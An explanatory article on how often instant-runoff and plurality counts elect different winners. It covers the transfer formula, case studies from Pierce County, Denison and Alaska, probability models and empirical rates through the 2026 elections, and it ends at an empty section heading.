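# How often instant-runoff and plurality elections pick different winners

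## How plurality and instant-runoff counts can pick different winners

Instant-runoff voting (IRV) elects one person from ballots on which voters rank the candidates. Australia uses it to elect its House of Representatives, Maine and Alaska use it for federal elections, and several American cities, including San Francisco and Minneapolis, use it for local offices. Americans mostly call it ranked-choice voting, Australians call it preferential voting, and the British call it the alternative vote. The usual alternative is plurality voting, or first-past-the-post, in which each voter names one candidate and the candidate with the most votes wins, even without a majority.

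Reformers usually propose IRV as a remedy for plurality winners whom most voters did not choose. In most IRV elections, though, the candidate with the most first choices wins, as they would under plurality. How often the two methods produce different winners depends on how voters rank the candidates and, to a surprising degree, on which elections are included in the calculation.

### Two counts of the same ballots

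On a ranked ballot, the voter writes 1 beside their favourite candidate, 2 beside their next choice, and so on. In most American elections, the voter may stop ranking at any point. Some jurisdictions also limit the ballot length, which is the largest number of candidates a voter may rank. Minneapolis allows three, and Maine law permits a limit of five or more.

Officials begin an IRV count by tallying first choices. A candidate with more than half of them has a first-round majority and wins. If nobody does, officials eliminate the candidate with the fewest votes and transfer each of that candidate's ballots to the next remaining candidate ranked on it. They repeat this until a candidate has more than half of the ballots still in the count.

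A ballot is exhausted, and drops out of the count, when it ranks no remaining candidate. The Maine Legislature's counting statute, *Determination of winner in election for an office elected by ranked-choice voting*, extends the term to ballots with certain marking errors, such as two candidates at the same ranking when that ranking is the next to count. NCSL (2023), the association of American state legislatures, notes in a glossary that voters may also leave candidates unranked on purpose. An IRV winner therefore has a majority of the ballots that remain, which can be less than half of the ballots cast.

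A small example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods* has 21 voters and three candidates:

| Voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | A | C | B |
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 7 | B | C | A |
| 6 | C | B | A |

Suppose 21 voters rank three candidates, and A gets eight first choices, B seven and C six. A wins under plurality. Under instant-runoff voting (IRV), no candidate has the eleven votes needed for a majority, so C, who has the fewest, is eliminated. All six of C's ballots rank B next, and B beats A by 13 to 8. A was the first-round leader, meaning the candidate with the most first choices before any elimination, so B's victory is a come-from-behind win.

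Thirteen of the 21 voters rank C above A, and thirteen rank C above B. This makes C the Condorcet winner, the candidate who would beat every other candidate one against one. But C has the fewest first choices, so the IRV count eliminates C before C can face either A or B alone. The same ballots therefore elect A under plurality, B under IRV and C under a rule that elects the Condorcet winner. Some sets of ballots have no Condorcet winner, because every candidate loses to at least one other.

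IRV takes its name from the two-round runoff, in which the top two candidates meet in a second election on a later day. With three candidates and fixed preferences, the two systems elect the same person, because eliminating the last-place candidate leaves the top two. With four or more candidates, they can differ because transferred votes can move a candidate from third place into the final two.

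### How large a lead can transfers overturn?

Suppose three candidates remain. The leader has *a* votes, the second candidate *b* and the third *c*. Officials eliminate the third candidate and look at the *c* ballots. A share *e* of them is exhausted, which leaves *c*(1 − *e*) ballots to transfer. Of those, a share *s* goes to the second candidate and the rest to the leader. The final totals are

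leader: *a* + *c*(1 − *e*)(1 − *s*)

second candidate: *b* + *c*(1 − *e*)*s*

The second candidate wins if the lower line exceeds the upper one, and collecting terms gives

*c*(1 − *e*)(2*s* − 1) > *a* − *b*

The right-hand side is the leader's lead. The left-hand side is the second candidate's net gain from the transfers. The factor 2*s* − 1 appears because a ballot that goes to the second candidate narrows the gap by one vote and a ballot that goes to the leader widens it by one. If the transfers split evenly, *s* is one half and the net gain is zero, however many ballots move. Solving for *s* gives the share of transferred votes that the second candidate needs:

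*s* > ½ + (*a* − *b*) / (2*c*(1 − *e*))

The second candidate met this condition in the November 2008 election for county executive in Pierce County, Washington, the county around Tacoma. The four candidates were Shawn Bunney, a Republican; Pat McCarthy and Calvin Goings, both Democrats; and Mike Lonergan, an independent. Bunney led on first choices with 105,057 votes to McCarthy's 79,235. Lonergan was eliminated first, with 45,330 votes. Bunney's lead then grew by only 660 votes, as Bunney gained 13,633 and McCarthy 12,973.

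*An Examination of Ranked Choice Voting in the United States, 2004-2022* (Graham-Squire and McCune, 2023), a study of ballot data from 182 American IRV elections, gives the vote counts for the next stage. With three candidates left, Bunney had 118,690 votes, McCarthy 92,208 and Goings 77,427. About a quarter of Goings's ballots (19,687) were exhausted, which left 57,740 to transfer. McCarthy needed about 72.9% of them to make up her 26,482-vote deficit. She got 44,138, or about 76.4%, while Bunney got 13,602, and McCarthy won by 136,346 to 132,292.

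Bunney's long lead was fragile because McCarthy and Goings had split the Democratic first choices, and the transfers reunited most of those votes. According to the full rankings, Bunney would have lost to either Democrat alone, to McCarthy by the margin just given and to Goings by 136,929 to 131,020. McCarthy would also have beaten Goings, by 119,583 to 105,088, which made her the Condorcet winner among the three.

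The race was still close. Bunney would have won if about 35% of Goings's ballots had been exhausted instead of 25%, with the transferable ballots splitting in the same proportions. The limit of three rankings explains little of the exhaustion, because a voter who ranks three of the four names on the ballot has in effect ranked them all. Many voters ranked fewer candidates than they could. Pierce County's *Pierce Co WA 2008 IRV Recap*, a set of slides on the election, reports that 91,510 voters gave no second choice for executive, out of 312,771 ranked ballots.

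Two other contests, one in Australia and one in Alaska, fit the same formula:

| Contest, with three candidates left | Leader's lead | Ballots transferred | Share the second candidate needed | Share received |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pierce County executive, 2008 | 26,482 | 57,740 | 72.9% | 76.4% |
| Denison, Australian House, 2010 | 7,640 | 15,835 | 74.1% | 79.1% |
| Alaska, US House special election, August 2022 | 16,825 | 42,548 | 69.8% | 63.6% |

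In Alaska, the Democrat, Mary Peltola, led two Republicans, Sarah Palin and Nick Begich. Begich was eliminated with 53,810 votes. Palin had the lowest target in the table but missed it, because 15,478 of Begich's voters ranked Peltola next and another 11,262 ranked neither finalist. Based on party alone, one would have expected Palin to receive a much larger share of his votes. Begich was the Condorcet winner, so plurality and IRV can elect the same candidate even when another would have won every one-against-one contest.

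In Denison, a seat in Tasmania, an elimination before the count reached three candidates helped decide the winner. In the count published in the Australian Electoral Commission's *How the House of Representatives result is determined* (2019), Jonathan Jackson of the Labor Party had 35.8% of first choices, Cameron Simpkins of the Liberal Party had 22.6%, and Andrew Wilkie, an independent, had 21.3%. When the Greens candidate was eliminated, 6,635 ballots went to Wilkie and only 1,049 to Simpkins, which moved Wilkie into second place. Simpkins was eliminated next, and his ballots put Wilkie ahead of Jackson. None of those ballots was exhausted, because Australian federal elections require voters to number every candidate. A two-round runoff on the same first choices would have excluded Wilkie and matched Jackson against Simpkins.

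The inequality also shows that the challenger needs a larger share of the transfers when the lead is larger or when there are fewer votes to transfer, and exhausted ballots reduce that number further. Transfers that split roughly evenly leave the order unchanged, as Lonergan's did in Pierce County. With three candidates left, a leader with at least twice the votes of the second candidate cannot be overtaken, whatever voters' second choices are. Even if every one of the eliminated candidate's ballots went to the challenger, *c* would have to exceed *a* − *b*, which is at least *b*, and *c* cannot be larger than *b*.

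### What it means for preferences to matter

News reports and advocates often say that preferences "decided" an IRV election or that the rankings "mattered". This can mean that officials counted lower choices, that those choices changed the winner, or that they changed only the margin.

The Australian Electoral Commission distributes preferences (voters' lower choices) in every seat, partly to produce national statistics on support for the two main party groupings. These transfers cannot change the result where one candidate already has more than half of the first choices. The commission's election-night table *Seats decided on preferences* (2025) covers only seats where nobody had a first-round majority and a distribution was needed to find the winner. It includes both seats where the first-round leader lost and seats where the leader won after transfers, so a reader could easily overestimate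 how often the leader lost.

The two counts pick different winners only when there is a come-from-behind win, in which a candidate who trailed on first choices wins after the transfers. This happened in Pierce County and Denison but not in Alaska, where Peltola led on first choices and still won after the transfers cut her lead over Palin from 16,825 votes to 5,233. A close result like this may still affect how the winner governs or who decides to run next time.

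Advocates also publish measures of participation in the final round. FairVote, an American organisation that campaigns for IRV, compares the finalists' combined share of the vote in the first round with their share in the last. Its *With ranked choice voting, 17% more votes make a difference* reports that the number of votes counting for finalists rises by 17% on average. This usefully shows how many more voters had a say between the last two candidates, but it doesn't show how often results change, as the title might suggest. If both finalists gain equally from transfers, the measure rises while the winner and the gap between them stay the same.

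### Which elections belong in the denominator

FairVote's average is 17% across all the contests in its data and 30% across those that went beyond the first round. The first figure is lower because each race decided on first choices adds a zero to the average. Including these races lowers the rate of come-from-behind wins in the same way.

A contest with two candidates gives one of them a majority, barring a tie, so plurality and IRV must agree. They must also agree where a larger field produces a first-round majority. Every disagreement comes from the contests that are left. Take an invented set of 200 elections, of which 50 have only two candidates. Of the other 150, 60 end with a first-round majority and 90 do not, and in 9 of those 90 the leader loses:

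| Elections in the denominator | Number | Come-from-behind wins | Rate | Agreement rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All contests | 200 | 9 | 4.5% | 95.5% |
| Three or more candidates | 150 | 9 | 6% | 94% |
| No first-round majority | 90 | 9 | 10% | 90% |

The agreement rate is the share of a stated set of elections in which two rules pick the same winner from the same ballots. Here it drops from 95.5% to 90%, although no voter changed a ranking. The same kind of shift appears in American elections. FairVote's *Data on RCV* reports that its 32 come-from-behind wins make up 6% of contests with three or more candidates and 9% of those that took more than one round.

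The right denominator depends on the question. A city council estimating how many of its future winners IRV would change needs the rate for all contests, including uncompetitive ones, because it will hold those too. Someone studying how often first-round leaders still win after transfers needs to exclude races in which transfers could not change the winner. Graham-Squire and McCune did this for their 182 elections because the flaws they were looking for can appear only when no candidate has a first-round majority. They add that at least 100 other American contests did have such a majority, and that including them would lower all their rates. Many published figures use contests with three or more candidates, which is probably the hardest denominator to interpret. When a minor candidate enters a lopsided two-way race, that race joins the denominator even though IRV and plurality would almost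 certainly pick the same winner.

The number of rounds is only a rough guide to whether a contest had a first-round majority. Under its rules for 2008, Pierce County stopped counting as soon as a candidate had a majority of the ballots still being counted. The Maine Legislature requires a first-round winner to have more than half of all ballots cast for the office, including those with a blank first ranking, so a candidate with a majority of the valid first choices can still face further rounds. A fair comparison between places has to start from the first-choice totals.

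Maine also requires its secretary of state to post the cast vote record, the file of anonymized individual ballots, on a public website. Anyone can use such a file to run both counts and compare the winners, though the plurality count assumes that each voter would have given their single vote to the candidate they ranked first.

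## What probability models predict

Probability models predict how often plurality and IRV would agree across all possible electorates, given an assumption about how likely each electorate is. A cast vote record shows only whether they agree in one election. A researcher can draw electorates at random and run both counts on each, or use algebra to find the share that give different winners. The result depends heavily on the assumption. With three candidates, the rate of disagreement ranges from about 12% to 25% under common assumptions.

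Some of these calculations compare plurality with a two-round runoff instead of IRV. With three candidates and complete rankings, this gives the same answer.

### Two ways to draw an electorate

Three candidates can be ranked in six ways. Under *impartial culture*, each voter picks one of the six rankings at random, independently of everyone else. *Can Ranked-Choice Voting Elect the Least Popular Candidate?* (McCune and Wilson, 2026) compares this to rolling a die. Under *impartial anonymous culture*, every possible division of the electorate among the six rankings is equally likely.

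Impartial culture and impartial anonymous culture give different probabilities even with two voters and three candidates. Under impartial culture, the 36 possible pairs of ballots are equally likely. Two of those pairs have one ABC ballot and one BCA ballot, and only one has two ABC ballots, so the mixed result is twice as likely. Impartial anonymous culture ignores who cast which ballot and treats the 21 possible divisions as equally likely, so these two results each have a probability of 1/21. Impartial culture therefore favours even divisions, and with thousands of voters nearly all its results are close to even.

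### When every division is equally likely

Under impartial anonymous culture, the probability that plurality and IRV pick different winners approaches 71/576, or about 12.3%, as the electorate grows. Schürmann (2011), in *Exploiting Polyhedral Symmetries in Social Choice*, reports this figure for the runoff and credits it to Lepelley, Louichi and Smaoui. Such probabilities are usually calculated geometrically. Wilson and Pritchard (2012), in *Probability Calculations Under the IAC Hypothesis*, treat each division of the electorate as a point in a many-sided solid. The probability of an outcome is the share of the solid's volume filled by the divisions that produce it.

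The same figure also follows from the transfer formula for three candidates. If *a*, *b* and *c* are now the three candidates' shares of first choices, in order, and no ballots are exhausted, the second candidate needs more than ½ + (*a* − *b*)/(2*c*) of the transfers. Impartial anonymous culture makes every split of the third candidate's voters equally likely, so the chance of a come-from-behind win is

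½ − (*a* − *b*)/(2*c*) = (*b* + *c* − *a*)/(2*c*)

or zero if the leader has a majority. If the candidates have 40%, 35% and 25% of first choices, the chance is 40%. If they have 45%, 30% and 25%, it is 20%.

The last step is to average over all possible first-choice shares. These are not equally likely. A candidate with many supporters has more ways to divide them between the two possible second choices, so each set of shares gets a weight proportional to *abc*. Multiplying by 120 makes the weights add up to one, and multiplying by six covers the possible orders of the candidates:

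6 × ∬ 120*abc* × (*b* + *c* − *a*)/(2*c*) d*b* d*a* = 45 ∫ *a*(1 − 2*a*)(3*a* − 1)(*a* + 1) d*a* = 71/576

In the single integral, the leader's share *a* runs from one third, its smallest possible value, to one half, above which the leader wins with a majority.

*The Negative Participation Paradox in Three-Candidate Instant Runoff Elections* (McCune and Wilson, 2024) puts the probability that no candidate has a first-round majority at 7/16 for these random electorates. In the other 9/16 of cases, both rules elect the majority candidate. Dividing the overall probability of disagreement, 71/576, by 7/16 gives 71/252, so the rules disagree in about 28% of elections without a first-round majority.

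Under the same assumption, Wilson and Pritchard calculate that plurality and the Borda count, which gives two points for a first place and one for a second, pick different winners about 17.6% of the time. IRV disagrees with plurality less often than the Borda count does.

### When every voter chooses at random

The corresponding figure for impartial culture is about 24.5%. McCune and Wilson's 2024 paper studies a paradox in which extra ballots ranking a candidate last make that candidate win. They needed the figure because this paradox can occur only if plurality and IRV pick different winners.

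Their calculation is also geometric. In a large electorate, each of the six rankings gets close to one sixth of the ballots, and the small departures from one sixth are equally likely to point in any direction. The two methods pick different winners if, for example, A leads, B is second and C is third, and B beats A after C is eliminated. This requires three inequalities: A has more first choices than B, B has more than C, and more voters prefer B to A than the reverse. These define a triangle on the surface of a sphere, with angles of about 60°, 35.3° and 114.1°. The angles add up to about 29.4° more than the 180° of a flat triangle. The triangle's area is proportional to this excess, and the whole sphere corresponds to 720°, so the triangle covers about 4.08% of the surface. The candidates can finish in six equally likely orders, so the total probability of different winners is 24.5%.

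The rate is high because almost every election is a near tie. With 90,000 voters, each candidate receives 30,000 first choices on average, with a standard deviation of only about 141. A majority would require 15,000 more, over 100 standard deviations above the average. The leader is ahead of the second candidate by about 150 votes on average. The third candidate's 30,000 or so ballots split almost evenly when they transfer, but the net gain for one finalist over the other has a standard deviation of about 170 votes, so the transfers often reverse the lead.

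*Candidate Incentive Distributions* (2023), a study of how voting methods shape candidates' incentives, describes impartial culture as "extremely simple (and unrealistic)" because it makes all the candidates almost equally popular in a large electorate. By contrast, Bunney led the first round in Pierce County by more than 25,000 votes.

Both assumptions can also allow ballots that rank only one candidate, which makes nine kinds of ballot instead of six. McCune and Wilson's 2024 results for these cases imply the following rates:

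| Assumption, with three candidates | No first-round majority | Winners differ, all contests | Winners differ, contests without a majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impartial anonymous culture, complete rankings | 43.8% | 12.3% | 28.2% |
| Impartial anonymous culture, single-choice ballots allowed | 56.6% | 11.7% | 20.7% |
| Impartial culture, complete rankings | 100% | 24.5% | 24.5% |
| Impartial culture, single-choice ballots allowed | 100% | 21.4% | 21.4% |

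When voters rank every candidate, instant-runoff and plurality pick different winners about twice as often under impartial culture as under the other model. This is only because impartial culture never produces a first-round majority. Among contests where nobody has a majority, its rate is the lower of the two. Single-choice ballots lower the rate in every comparison.

### Voters and candidates on a line

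Neither assumption accounts for some candidates being more alike than others. Under both, a voter who ranks the most left-wing candidate first is as likely to rank the most right-wing candidate second as the one in the middle. *Spatial models* avoid this by giving voters and candidates positions, usually on a line from left to right, and having each voter rank the candidates from nearest to farthest.

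Tomlinson, Ugander and Kleinberg (2023), in *The Moderating Effect of Instant Runoff Voting*, give an example with four candidates. The line runs from 0 to 1, and voters are spread evenly along it:

| Candidate and position | First choices | After B's elimination | After A's elimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, at 0.20 | 25% | 30% | – |
| B, at 0.30 | 10% | – | – |
| C, at 0.40 | 27.5% | 32.5% | 62.5% |
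| D, at 0.85 | 37.5% | 37.5% | 37.5% |

D wins under plurality because three candidates split the voters on the other side. Under IRV, those voters' ballots combine behind C, who wins. If more voters were near the centre, C would win under both rules. If voters clustered towards the two ends, D would still win under plurality, but A would win under IRV.

The main result is that when voters are spread evenly and at least one candidate stands in the interval from 1/6 to 5/6, the IRV winner must come from that interval. Tomlinson and colleagues call this interval an *exclusion zone*.

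The reason is that the last candidate left inside the zone cannot be eliminated. While there are rivals on both sides, the nearest are below 1/6 and above 5/6, so they are more than 2/3 apart. The inside candidate gets the voters from halfway to one rival to halfway to the other, which is half that distance and so more than 1/3 of the vote. Somebody else must have less than 1/3, so the inside candidate survives the round. Once the rivals on one side are gone, the inside candidate is closer to the centre than anyone left and so has a majority.

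Plurality has no such zone. Any candidate who isn't exactly at one end of the line can win if enough rivals are added in the right places to split everyone else's vote. As the number of randomly placed candidates grows, the chance that the IRV winner comes from outside the zone falls towards zero, while the position of the plurality winner approaches an even spread over the whole line. With three random candidates, the winner comes from outside the zone 3.7% of the time under IRV and 11.3% under plurality. But the zone covers two thirds of the electorate, so the guarantee rules out only the outermost sixth on each side.

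In this model, with three random candidates and voters spread evenly, integrating over all possible positions shows that plurality and IRV disagree in exactly one quarter of contests. Half of the contests have a first-round majority winner, whom both rules elect, so the rules disagree in half of the rest. In seven ninths of the disagreements, IRV elects the middle candidate. In the others, it eliminates the middle candidate first and elects whichever of the outer two is nearer the centre.

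In this model, when the two methods pick different winners in a three-candidate race, the IRV winner is always closer to the centre. The plurality winner leads the first round, so the two winners must be the finalists, and if voters are symmetrically distributed, the finalist nearer the centre wins. Tomlinson and colleagues prove that the IRV winner is never more extreme than the plurality winner with up to four candidates, but can be with five or more.

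IRV does not always elect the most central candidate. When voters and candidates are placed on a line, the candidate closest to the median voter is the Condorcet winner, but rivals on both sides can leave that candidate with too few first choices to avoid elimination. Researchers call this a *center squeeze*.

The moderating effect reverses if more than a third of voters are in the leftmost quarter of the line and more than a third are in the rightmost quarter. IRV then cannot elect a moderate if both extremes have a candidate. The result also assumes that politics has a single dimension. Tomlinson and colleagues cite evidence that American opinion comes close to this, since a voter's view on one issue, such as taxes or gun control, predicts their views on many others. But Tomlinson, Ugander and Kleinberg prove in *Exclusion Zones of Instant Runoff Voting* (2025) that when voters are spread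 evenly over a rectangle or a higher-dimensional box, IRV has no exclusion zone smaller than the whole space. Some irregular spaces do have one. IRV may still favour moderates on average in two dimensions, but having a moderate candidate no longer guarantees a moderate winner.

### How the models compare with real ballots

In their 2024 paper, McCune and Wilson also examined ballots from 361 single-winner elections with at least three candidates. Most were American, and the rest came from Scotland and the American Psychological Association. The ballot data for the American political elections came from a repository run by FairVote, which campaigns for IRV, but McCune and Wilson computed the winners from the ballots. In elections with more than three candidates, they ran the IRV count until three remained and treated the leader at that point as the plurality winner. That candidate may not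 have led the first round, so the results are better suited to testing three-candidate models than to measuring how often first-round leaders lose.

The winners differed in 26 of the 361 elections, or 7.2%. Disagreement was possible only in the 244 elections where no candidate had a majority, and the rate among those was 10.7%. Every rate in the last column of the table above is at least about twice that, and the model with voters spread evenly on a line gives 50%.

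Impartial culture overestimates how often the two rules disagree mainly because it has no dominant candidates, who keep the rules in agreement in real elections. Impartial anonymous culture has about as many dominant candidates as real elections do. *Instant Runoff Voting and the Reinforcement Paradox* (McCune and Wilson, 2025) reports that 64 of 132 real elections with exactly three candidates (48%) had no first-round majority, slightly more than the 44% under impartial anonymous culture. That model must therefore overestimate disagreement mostly because of what happens after the first round.

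Real elections differ from the models partly because many voters don't rank every candidate. McCune and Wilson's 2026 paper reports that typically about 35% of voters rank only one candidate in American three-candidate contests, excluding those where one candidate had more than 70% of first choices. In their 2024 paper, they filled in the short ballots by assuming that voters who ranked only one candidate would have split between the other two in the same proportions as that candidate's other supporters. This raised the number of elections in which the two methods picked different winners from 26 to 41, which is 11.4% of all the elections and 16.8% of those where no candidate had a majority of first choices.

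Filling in the short ballots changed the winner of the 2022 race for mayor of Corvallis, Oregon. Maughan led Struthers by 7,917 votes to 7,147, with Hogg third. Of Hogg's ballots, 2,712 went to Struthers, 1,976 went to Maughan, and 847 ranked nobody else, so Maughan won by 34 votes. With the short ballots filled in, Struthers would have won by 99. Nobody knows whether those 847 voters had a second choice, so the adjustment gives only a rough estimate of the effect of short rankings.

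Even after this adjustment, the real rate is well below the 28.2% that the impartial anonymous culture model predicts for complete rankings. Part of the gap probably comes from weak third candidates. McCune and Wilson (2025) observe that in real elections the IRV runner-up tends to be much stronger than the third-place candidate. In one 2023 Minneapolis council race, the third candidate had only 3.6% of first choices to transfer. Candidates with many first choices also tend to get many second choices. A well-known incumbent who leads the first count is likely to be the second choice of many other voters, but the random models give the leader no such advantage.

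Parties probably contribute as well. When a party settles on one candidate before the election, its supporters' first choices are not split, so transfers have fewer votes to combine. In the spatial model, candidates' positions are random, and two candidates often split the voters on one side. Parties have good reason to prevent such splits but do not always succeed, as with the two Democrats in Pierce County.

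## How often the first-round leader has lost in American elections

FairVote, which campaigns for instant-runoff voting, keeps the fullest American count of elections in which the first-round leader lost. By July 2026 it had recorded 32 since 2004. The eventual winner was second in the first round in 30 of them and third in the other two.

FairVote's figures suggest that the first-round leader has lost about one in sixteen contests with three or more candidates, and about one in ten of those that went past the first round. The exact rates are uncertain because the published figures don't quite match. If the leader's 32 losses were 6% of contests with three or more candidates and 9% of those that went past the first round, there were about 530 such contests, and about 355 went past the first round. But FairVote also reports roughly 500 contests with at least three candidates, about 60% of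 which went past the first round. That would make 300, and leaders would have lost nearly 11% of them. Rounding can explain the difference. If there were 540 contests and 340 went past the first round, the rates would be 5.9% and 9.4%, and 63% of contests would have gone past the first round, all close to the published figures.

Smart Politics, a site hosted by the University of Minnesota, independently found a similar result in all 81 single-seat elections held under IRV in Minneapolis, St. Paul and St. Louis Park from 2009 to 2020. A candidate had a first-round majority in 57 of them. The first-round leader lost two of the other 24, or 8.3%. Both losses were in Minneapolis council races in 2017, where Ginger Jentzen lost to Steve Fletcher in Ward 3 and Barb Johnson, the incumbent, lost to Phillipe Cunningham in Ward 4. Smart Politics had no stake in whether the figure was high or low. It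 was mainly examining the claim that IRV does away with plurality winners, and it found that half of the 24 winners finished with less than a majority of the vote.

First-round leaders used to lose a smaller share of American IRV contests. Nathan Lockwood of Rank the Vote, another group that campaigns for IRV, wrote after New York City's 2021 primaries that leaders had lost about 4% of all contests and 12% of those without a first-round majority. Those two rates imply that only about a third of contests lacked a first-round majority, compared with the 60% or so that now go past the first round. The overall rate seems to have risen because more contests go past the first round, while leaders in those contests lose no more often than before. Any two-candidate races in Lockwood's total would also have lowered his overall rate, which could explain some of the change.

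### Winning from third place

Two American candidates have won from third place with the help of early transfers, as Andrew Wilkie did in Denison. Both won seats on the San Francisco Board of Supervisors, Malia Cohen in District 10 in 2010 and Myrna Melgar in District 7 in 2020. (FairVote's page mistakenly names Connie Chan as the 2010 winner in one place.) Cohen's race had more than 20 candidates. In a field that large, a candidate can lead with a small share of first choices, so third place is weak evidence of how many voters would accept a candidate over the others.

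FairVote's ballot analysis found that Cohen and Melgar were both Condorcet winners. A two-round runoff with the same first choices would have excluded both. In the other 30 cases the eventual winner was in the top two, so a top-two runoff would also have given that candidate a second chance.

### Mayors and Alaska

Lockwood argues that the overall rate understates the effect of IRV on important offices, and gives mayors as the main example:

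| Contests | Come-from-behind wins | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| United States since 2004, three or more candidates | 32 of about 530 | 6% |
| New York City primaries, 2021 | 3 of 63 | 4.8% |
| Three Minnesota cities, 2009–2020, all single-seat contests | 2 of 81 | 2.5% |
| Three Minnesota cities, contests without a first-round majority | 2 of 24 | 8.3% |
| Mayors, 2000–2018, three or more candidates | 3 of 25 | 12% |

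The mayoral rate is twice the national one, but it is based on only three losses in 25 contests. With one fewer loss, it would have been 8%. Even if the true mayoral rate were 6%, the same as the national rate, there would be an almost one in five chance of three or more losses in 25 contests.

First-round leaders may lose more often in mayoral races than in council races, because an open mayoral seat attracts several well-known candidates, who can divide the first choices more evenly than a council incumbent and two little-known challengers would. Results were mixed in the prominent mayoral contests of 2025. Zohran Mamdani led and won the Democratic primary in New York, and Jacob Frey led and won in Minneapolis. In St. Paul, the incumbent, Melvin Carter, led on first choices but lost to Kaohly Her.

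FairVote also reports that come-from-behind wins are more common in Alaska, but gives no rate. Alaska holds a single primary for all parties and sends the top four candidates to an IRV general election, so two or three Republicans can split the party's first-choice votes in November. Elsewhere, a party primary would usually have reduced them to one. Transfers between candidates of the same party would also explain why, according to FairVote, every come-from-behind winner in Alaska so far belonged to the party with the most first choices in that contest.

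The explanation is plausible, but the best-known statewide results don't support a higher rate. Mary Peltola led and won the August 2022 special election even though two Republicans split their party's vote. In November 2026 the leaders won all three of the main statewide races. Any evidence for a higher rate would have to come from legislative races, which are far more numerous.

### The 2026 elections

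In 2026 IRV was used for the first time in Washington, DC, and decided several major contests in Maine and Alaska. Five of the contests that went to a final pair show how much the leader's safety depended on the number of ballots available to transfer:

| Contest | Leader's first choices | Rival's first choices | Share of transfers the rival needed | Share the rival got | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
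| Maine governor, Democratic primary | Shah, 27% | Pingree, 23% | 54% | 68% | Pingree |
| Maine 2nd District, Democratic primary | Baldacci, 32% | Dunlap, 29% | 55% | 63% | Dunlap |
| Maine governor, Republican primary | Charles, 38% | Midgley, 20% | 97% | 56% | Charles |
| Alaska, US House | Begich, 47.5% | Hill, 41.7% | 97% | about 76% | Begich |
| Multnomah County chair, Oregon | Singleton, 47% | Brim-Edwards, 32% | 97% | 60% | Singleton |

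The needed shares are calculated with the transfer formula, treating the ballots of all the eliminated candidates as one group. Most are approximate because the published percentages are rounded. The rival got more than half of the transferred ballots in all five contests. That was enough to win Maine's two Democratic primaries, because the lead was small and a large share of the ballots transferred. In the other three contests, the rival would have needed almost every transferred ballot to win.

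The leader's margin alone doesn't show how vulnerable the lead is. Begich led by less than six points in Alaska and Charles by 18 in Maine, but to overtake them, their rivals needed to do almost equally well among voters who had backed other candidates. Charles's lead was about as vulnerable as Begich's because many more voters in the Maine primary had backed other candidates.

#### Maine

First-round leaders lost two major contests in Maine's primaries on June 9. In the Democratic race for governor, Nirav Shah, a former director of the state's public health agency, led Hannah Pingree, a former speaker of the Maine House, in the first round. According to FairVote's *Maine releases ranked choice voting primary results*, only half of the voters ranked either of them first, and another 89,542 ranked at least one of them lower. Pingree got about two thirds of those 89,542 ballots. She won 56.2%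 to 43.8%, according to Bangor Daily News' *How ranked choice voting produced surprises in all of Maine's big primaries* (2026).

Pingree and fellow candidates Shenna Bellows and Troy Jackson had each agreed to ask their supporters to rank the other two. According to FairVote's *Analyzing Maine's primary results*, which uses the cast vote record, 62% of ballots that ranked Bellows first ended up counting for Pingree and 26% for Shah. Of the ballots that ranked Jackson first, 58% went to Pingree and 24% to Shah. Supporters of Angus King III, who was not part of the agreement, also preferred Pingree, but only by 39% to 30%.

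The Democratic primary for the 2nd Congressional District was closer. Joe Baldacci, Matt Dunlap and Jordan Wood finished the first round within 2,300 votes of one another, out of nearly 79,000. Paige Loud, the fourth candidate, had about 10%, and her ballots split fairly evenly among the other three. Wood's ballots went to Dunlap over Baldacci by about three to two, and Dunlap won by 52.5% to 47.5%.

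These results surprised commentators, but there were already signs after the first round that the leaders might lose. Before the official count, the Bangor Daily News combined the first-round results with polling to simulate the transfers. Shah won in about 25% of the simulations, Baldacci in about 64%, and Bobby Charles, the Republican leader, in about 76%. If those odds were right, the expected number of losses among the three leaders was between one and two.

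Charles beat Ben Midgley by 60.3% to 39.7%. The newspaper describes this as building on an 18-point lead. The lead did grow in percentage points, but it probably shrank in votes. FairVote reports that 56% of the 24,363 transferred ballots went to Midgley, which would have cut Charles's lead by about 2,900 votes. The percentage lead still grew because many other ballots were exhausted, which reduced the total number of votes counted.

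The Maine Secretary of State (2026) also ran IRV counts in two Republican legislative primaries. Chad Perkins, who won Senate District 4, was close to a majority on first choices, according to *Results of Maine's Ranked Choice Races* (2026), a summary by the law firm Preti. It is unclear who led in House District 58. The summary reports that the winner, Dexter Bridges, and Jeffrey Harris were one vote apart with 37% each, but the state eliminated Harris first in a three-candidate race, so Harris must have been last. The near-tie was presumably between Bridges and the other finalist, Lawrence Bessey, and either could have led. Leaders therefore lost two or three of Maine's five IRV counts that month.

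Dunlap returned in November as the Democratic nominee and lost to Paul LePage, a former Republican governor. Hutchinson (2026), in *Ranked choice voting confirms LePage win in Maine 2nd District*, gives LePage 170,263 first choices and Dunlap 164,845. LePage had 50.8% of the valid first choices, but Maine uses the share of all ballots cast, which was 49.9%, so the state ran further rounds. About 6,000 ballots had a blank or otherwise invalid first ranking. Most of these ranked nobody else, and LePage's lead grew from 5,418 votes to 5,458.

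For a comparison with plurality, LePage's race belongs with the races that had a first-round majority. Databases that count it as a multi-round contest slightly understate how often leaders lose such contests.

#### Washington, DC

First-round leaders did better in Washington's June primaries, where they won both Democratic council contests that went past the first round, according to FairVote's *Results from the first ranked choice voting election in Washington, DC*. Oye Owolewa led a field of nine for an at-large seat with 35% of first choices and won with 51%. In Ward 1, Aparna Raj led by 47% to 21% and won with 52%.

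Many of the other contests were one-sided. Janeese Lewis George won the Democratic primary for mayor with 54% of first choices, 19 points ahead of Kenyan McDuffie. The leaders in Wards 5 and 6 had 78% and 76%, according to *Here are the 2026 Democratic primary results* (2026) from The 51st, a local news outlet.

In November the Democratic nominees won first-choice majorities in every partisan race (Winger 2026, *Ranked Choice Voting Has Virtually no Impact in District of Columbia*). The single-winner contests that required transfers were for Advisory Neighborhood Commissions, local boards on which each member represents about 2,000 residents. *Results from Washington, DC’s ranked choice voting general election* (Reisman 2026) lists five of them in a preliminary count for FairVote.

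Reisman gives the winners' first-choice shares but not their opponents'. Karla Lewis, who started with 46% and finished with 56%, must have led the first round, because the runner-up finished with 44% of the remaining ballots and so cannot have started with more than 44% of the original ones. The same reasoning doesn't show whether the other four winners led. Daniel Aboagye, for example, started with 30% and finished with 50%, so he could have started in first or second place. A tally that includes these seats counts each of them as much as a governor's race.

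#### Alaska, Oregon and Colorado

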